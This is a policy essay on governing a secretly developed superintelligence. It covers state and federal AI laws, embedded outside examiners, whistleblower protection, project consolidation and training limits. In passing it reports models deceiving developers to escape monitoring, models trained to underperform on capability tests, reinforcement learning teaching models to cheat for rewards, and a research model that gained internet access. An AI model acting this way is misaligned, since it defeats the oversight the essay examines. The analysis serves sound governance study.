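The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence. A company that plans no release has no date from which to count the 30 days, though it may still ask the government to assess a model under development.

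The administration finished the voluntary framework for this testing in August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). CBS News also reports that the framework leaves out models anyone can download and that only participating companies may see the details. The government already had voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for risks from hacking and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

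The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). A bill called the FRONTIER Act might change this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, was adding disclosure and audit requirements for companies whose AI helps to build new models with little human involvement. These requirements would depend on how a company uses its AI, whether or not it sells it, so they could cover a secret system.

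Trahan also wants to let states keep stronger laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Senate draft would override state AI laws. If Congress overrode them without imposing its own requirements on internal use, developers would no longer have to tell any American government about the risks of the models they keep in-house.

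### What a developer could lawfully hide

Suppose the forty people who control an obedient superintelligence work for a large company in California. SB 53 doesn't require them to tell the public that the system exists, what it can do, how many people use it or what they use it for. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it allows them to say nothing.

Under California's SB 53, the developer would have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and an honest assessment of a superintelligence ought to alarm its readers. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. It must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime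 without meaningful human supervision. A system that obediently helps its developer influence elections does none of these things, so the developer could leave that use out of the summary.

A secret project with the federal government might be exempt even from this duty. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity.

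The penalties would not deter a company that expected to gain a great deal. The low end of one central guess at the cost of an intelligence explosion was $10 billion, and a $1 million fine is one ten-thousandth of that. New York can fine a company up to $3 million for each repeated violation, which is still very little. The company would probably worry more about exposure than about the fine.

SB 53 is more useful against loss of control. A developer must report when its model deceives the developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. The requirement applies even if nobody outside the company has used the model.

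### Disclosing capabilities without the recipe

Announcing a superintelligence could do harm. Even if the developer revealed nothing about its methods, rivals would learn that superintelligence was possible. Suppose a rival could spend $10 billion on a project worth $30 billion if it succeeds. If the rival thinks it has a 20% chance, the project is worth $6 billion on average, so it stays out. If the announcement raises its estimate to 50%, the project is worth $15 billion on average, so the rival goes ahead. Thieves would also learn which developer to target.

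The public might panic, and a frightened government might pass bad laws or seize the system. The California Legislature made a related argument for keeping companies' reports confidential, saying that publishing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Alarm also has benefits, since people who know about a danger can prepare for it and demand protection. A developer is badly placed to judge how much alarm is too much, because some of it would be aimed at the developer.

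A developer can try to avoid the worst of these harms through partial disclosure, telling the public what its system can do and why it considers the system safe, but withholding the weights and the training methods. Kokotajlo proposes disclosure of this kind, and Bostrom also treats openness about safety separately from openness about code. Anyone who wants to copy the system still has to steal the weights or do the research themselves. But partial disclosure doesn't prevent a race, because the rival in the example only needed to learn that the project was possible.

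A developer could reduce the pressure to race by telling a smaller audience first. Stix and colleagues recommend briefing cleared staff and officials before staff start using a model. Governments could offer energy and better security in return. These benefits would give a developer a reason to come forward, though a company that feared nationalisation might still prefer to say nothing.

The public could learn after a fixed delay, but the same delay hides larger advances as progress accelerates. A rule could instead require an announcement whenever the best internal model passed the best public one by a set margin, such as one doubling on an agreed set of tests. The developer might train its models to do badly on those tests, so someone else would have to run the tests.

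Readers of a published safety argument also need to know whether the withheld parts contradict it. SB 53 requires a company that redacts a published document to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. That helps investigators after harm has occurred, but preventing harm requires somebody to read the full version earlier.

### Letting outside examiners in

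In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI made a similar arrangement in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Both arrangements give evaluators more independence than METR had in its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI's staff could review and approve what METR published.

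Examiners would add little to the risk of a leak. If each person who knew the secret had a 1% chance of exposing it each year, adding six examiners to forty insiders would raise the chance of a leak within a year from 33% to 37%. A developer that sincerely wanted to use its lead for safety could accept this increase, and the examiners could confirm that it was using its lead that way.

A determined developer could still hide something under these terms. Most employees might know nothing about a deep secret, so an examiner with an ordinary employee's access might not find it either. The agreed scope could also leave out the project that matters. Examiners would have a better chance if they could see which jobs used the company's chips, since a superintelligence doing a great deal of work would need many chips. METR also lacks the legal powers of bank examiners, because it works at Anthropic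 only by agreement. Readers of a redacted report have to trust that the missing passages would not have changed its conclusions, unless the examiners are free to object publicly.

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September that commits them to independent outside auditors and oversight by board committees. The accord is not legally binding, though President Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

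Illinois is the first state to require yearly outside audits of large developers, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. The audits start in 2028, and Kokotajlo thinks there is an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of that year. The auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, and a company with a weak framework could pass this check.

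### Whether to protect staff who speak out

Employees who reveal a hidden system protect the public if secrecy is the main danger, but if the secret protects the public, revealing it could help a hostile state or start an AI race. A law can allow for both possibilities by protecting people who tell officials but not those who tell the press.

SB 53 takes this approach by forbidding developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear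 and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Late changes removed contractors from coverage, according to the California Assembly analysis. An engineer who discovered a secret loyalty in a model might therefore have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report violations of the law, and hiding a superintelligence may not be illegal.

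New York's act has no section on whistleblowers. Illinois will protect them starting in 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Earlier this year, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill that would have protected whistleblowers, but he told the panel Keith covered that he would bring it back.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how difficult such cases can be to judge. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust". It denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

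The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared what the company had said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. Companies need to be able to stop employees from carelessly sharing secrets, but a company could also give that reason when it wants to silence critics. The case also exposes a gap in SB 53, which does not protect employees' disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR. Both companies now have examiners on site, who would be much more useful if a rule let staff answer their questions without fear of dismissal.

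### One project or several

Having many rival projects creates more chances of an accident, but a single project may have nobody to restrain it. In an invented example where each project has an independent 5% chance of losing control of its system, the chance that at least one of five projects does so is 23%. If the five would keep one another from seizing power, a single project is safer only if the chance that its leaders seize power is below about 19%. But rivals may not restrain one another if they hide their best systems, because a company can't counter an ability it doesn't know about.

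Government control of a single project would add legal authority and improve security, but it would also put the best AI and an army under the same control. Stix and colleagues expect that many of the dangers of internal deployment would remain after a merger or a partial nationalisation. A secret federal project might also be exempt from the state laws described above. The case for a single project depends on whether a legislature, courts and rival parties can all inspect it, and is weakest if the reason for having one project is to keep it secret.

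Several projects are safer if each is open to inspection. According to 高, Google has proposed an independent body, supported by the industry and supervised by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits. If such a body examined every leading developer, it could notice that one was far ahead, even if it kept the details confidential.

### Whether to slow training

Slowing down makes sense if the extra time goes to safety and rivals do not use it to overtake. Anthropic put off its next main training run until January, believing it will lose little by waiting. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new leading models until its filters against misuse improve. This protects the public from misuse but lengthens the time when only insiders have the best models.

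Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research suits the problem of a hidden lead better, because it applies to internal use. Examiners could spend the two weeks testing the model before it helped build its successor. But Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and can end it, and Lifland's estimates suggest that neither measure will gain much time.

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it now trains such models without a live internet connection and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review could catch a danger that the second would miss, but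 OpenAI's leaders could approve a project they wanted to hide.

The insiders who spoke to Mills disagree about whether the control problems can be solved, and some fear that executives will choose profits over safety. If only one company stopped training, it could just lose its lead to a competitor, so some leaders want shared limits.

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

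The measure they suggest, which comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each word that actually comes next a probability *p*, then

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of *p*)

If a model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean would be 1/4 and the perplexity would be its inverse, 4. Better predictions mean a lower perplexity, so a limit could be a minimum perplexity. An examiner could measure an unreleased model's perplexity as soon as training ended, without waiting to see what the company did with the model.

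Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on 4 December and offered to work with OpenAI, but criticised the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error from rewards. Mills reports that this training drives much of the recent progress and teaches models to cheat for higher scores. A developer could formally stay within the limit while building a far more capable system. A common limit would also need examiners with access to every internal model, since a developer could break it unnoticed with a single undeclared model.

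American companies could agree on all this and still fear a Chinese project. In September the United States and China announced talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said the two countries should keep AI under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

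These statements don't limit training or let either country inspect the other's projects. The incident channel could still help if one government suspected the other of hiding a superintelligence, because the suspicious government could ask before acting. But it would have little reason to trust the answer without a way to check it, and an undeclared data centre would be hard to rule out.

### How the choices change

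Some of these measures are worth having even if a government doesn't know whether a hidden superintelligence would be dangerous. Confidential examiners and protected reports to officials would place little burden on a well-run secret project, and would mainly require time and paperwork from ordinary companies. Choosing between a public announcement and continued secrecy is harder without knowing the answer, because news of a superintelligence cannot be taken back.

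| Choice | If a hidden superintelligence would be catastrophic | If it would be protective | If it would matter little |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model too dangerous to sell | Restrict its use by staff too, and release a safer version | Keep it inside while defenders prepare | Weigh ordinary misuse against ordinary benefits |
| Disclosure | Tell the public what exists and what it can do, but withhold weights and methods | Brief a few cleared officials and delay the public announcement | Disclose what customers and investors need |
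| Outside examiners | Give them legal access to every model and to records of chip use | Admit a few who are bound to secrecy | Leave audits voluntary |
| Staff who speak out | Protect all workers, including contractors, and let them talk to examiners | Protect reports to cleared officials only | Rely on general employment law |
| Number of projects | Several under inspection, or one under shared public control | One careful project with a long lead | Let competition decide |
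| Pace of training | Slow down together, and count internal models | Slow the rivals, and let the leader spend its lead on safety | Set no special limits |
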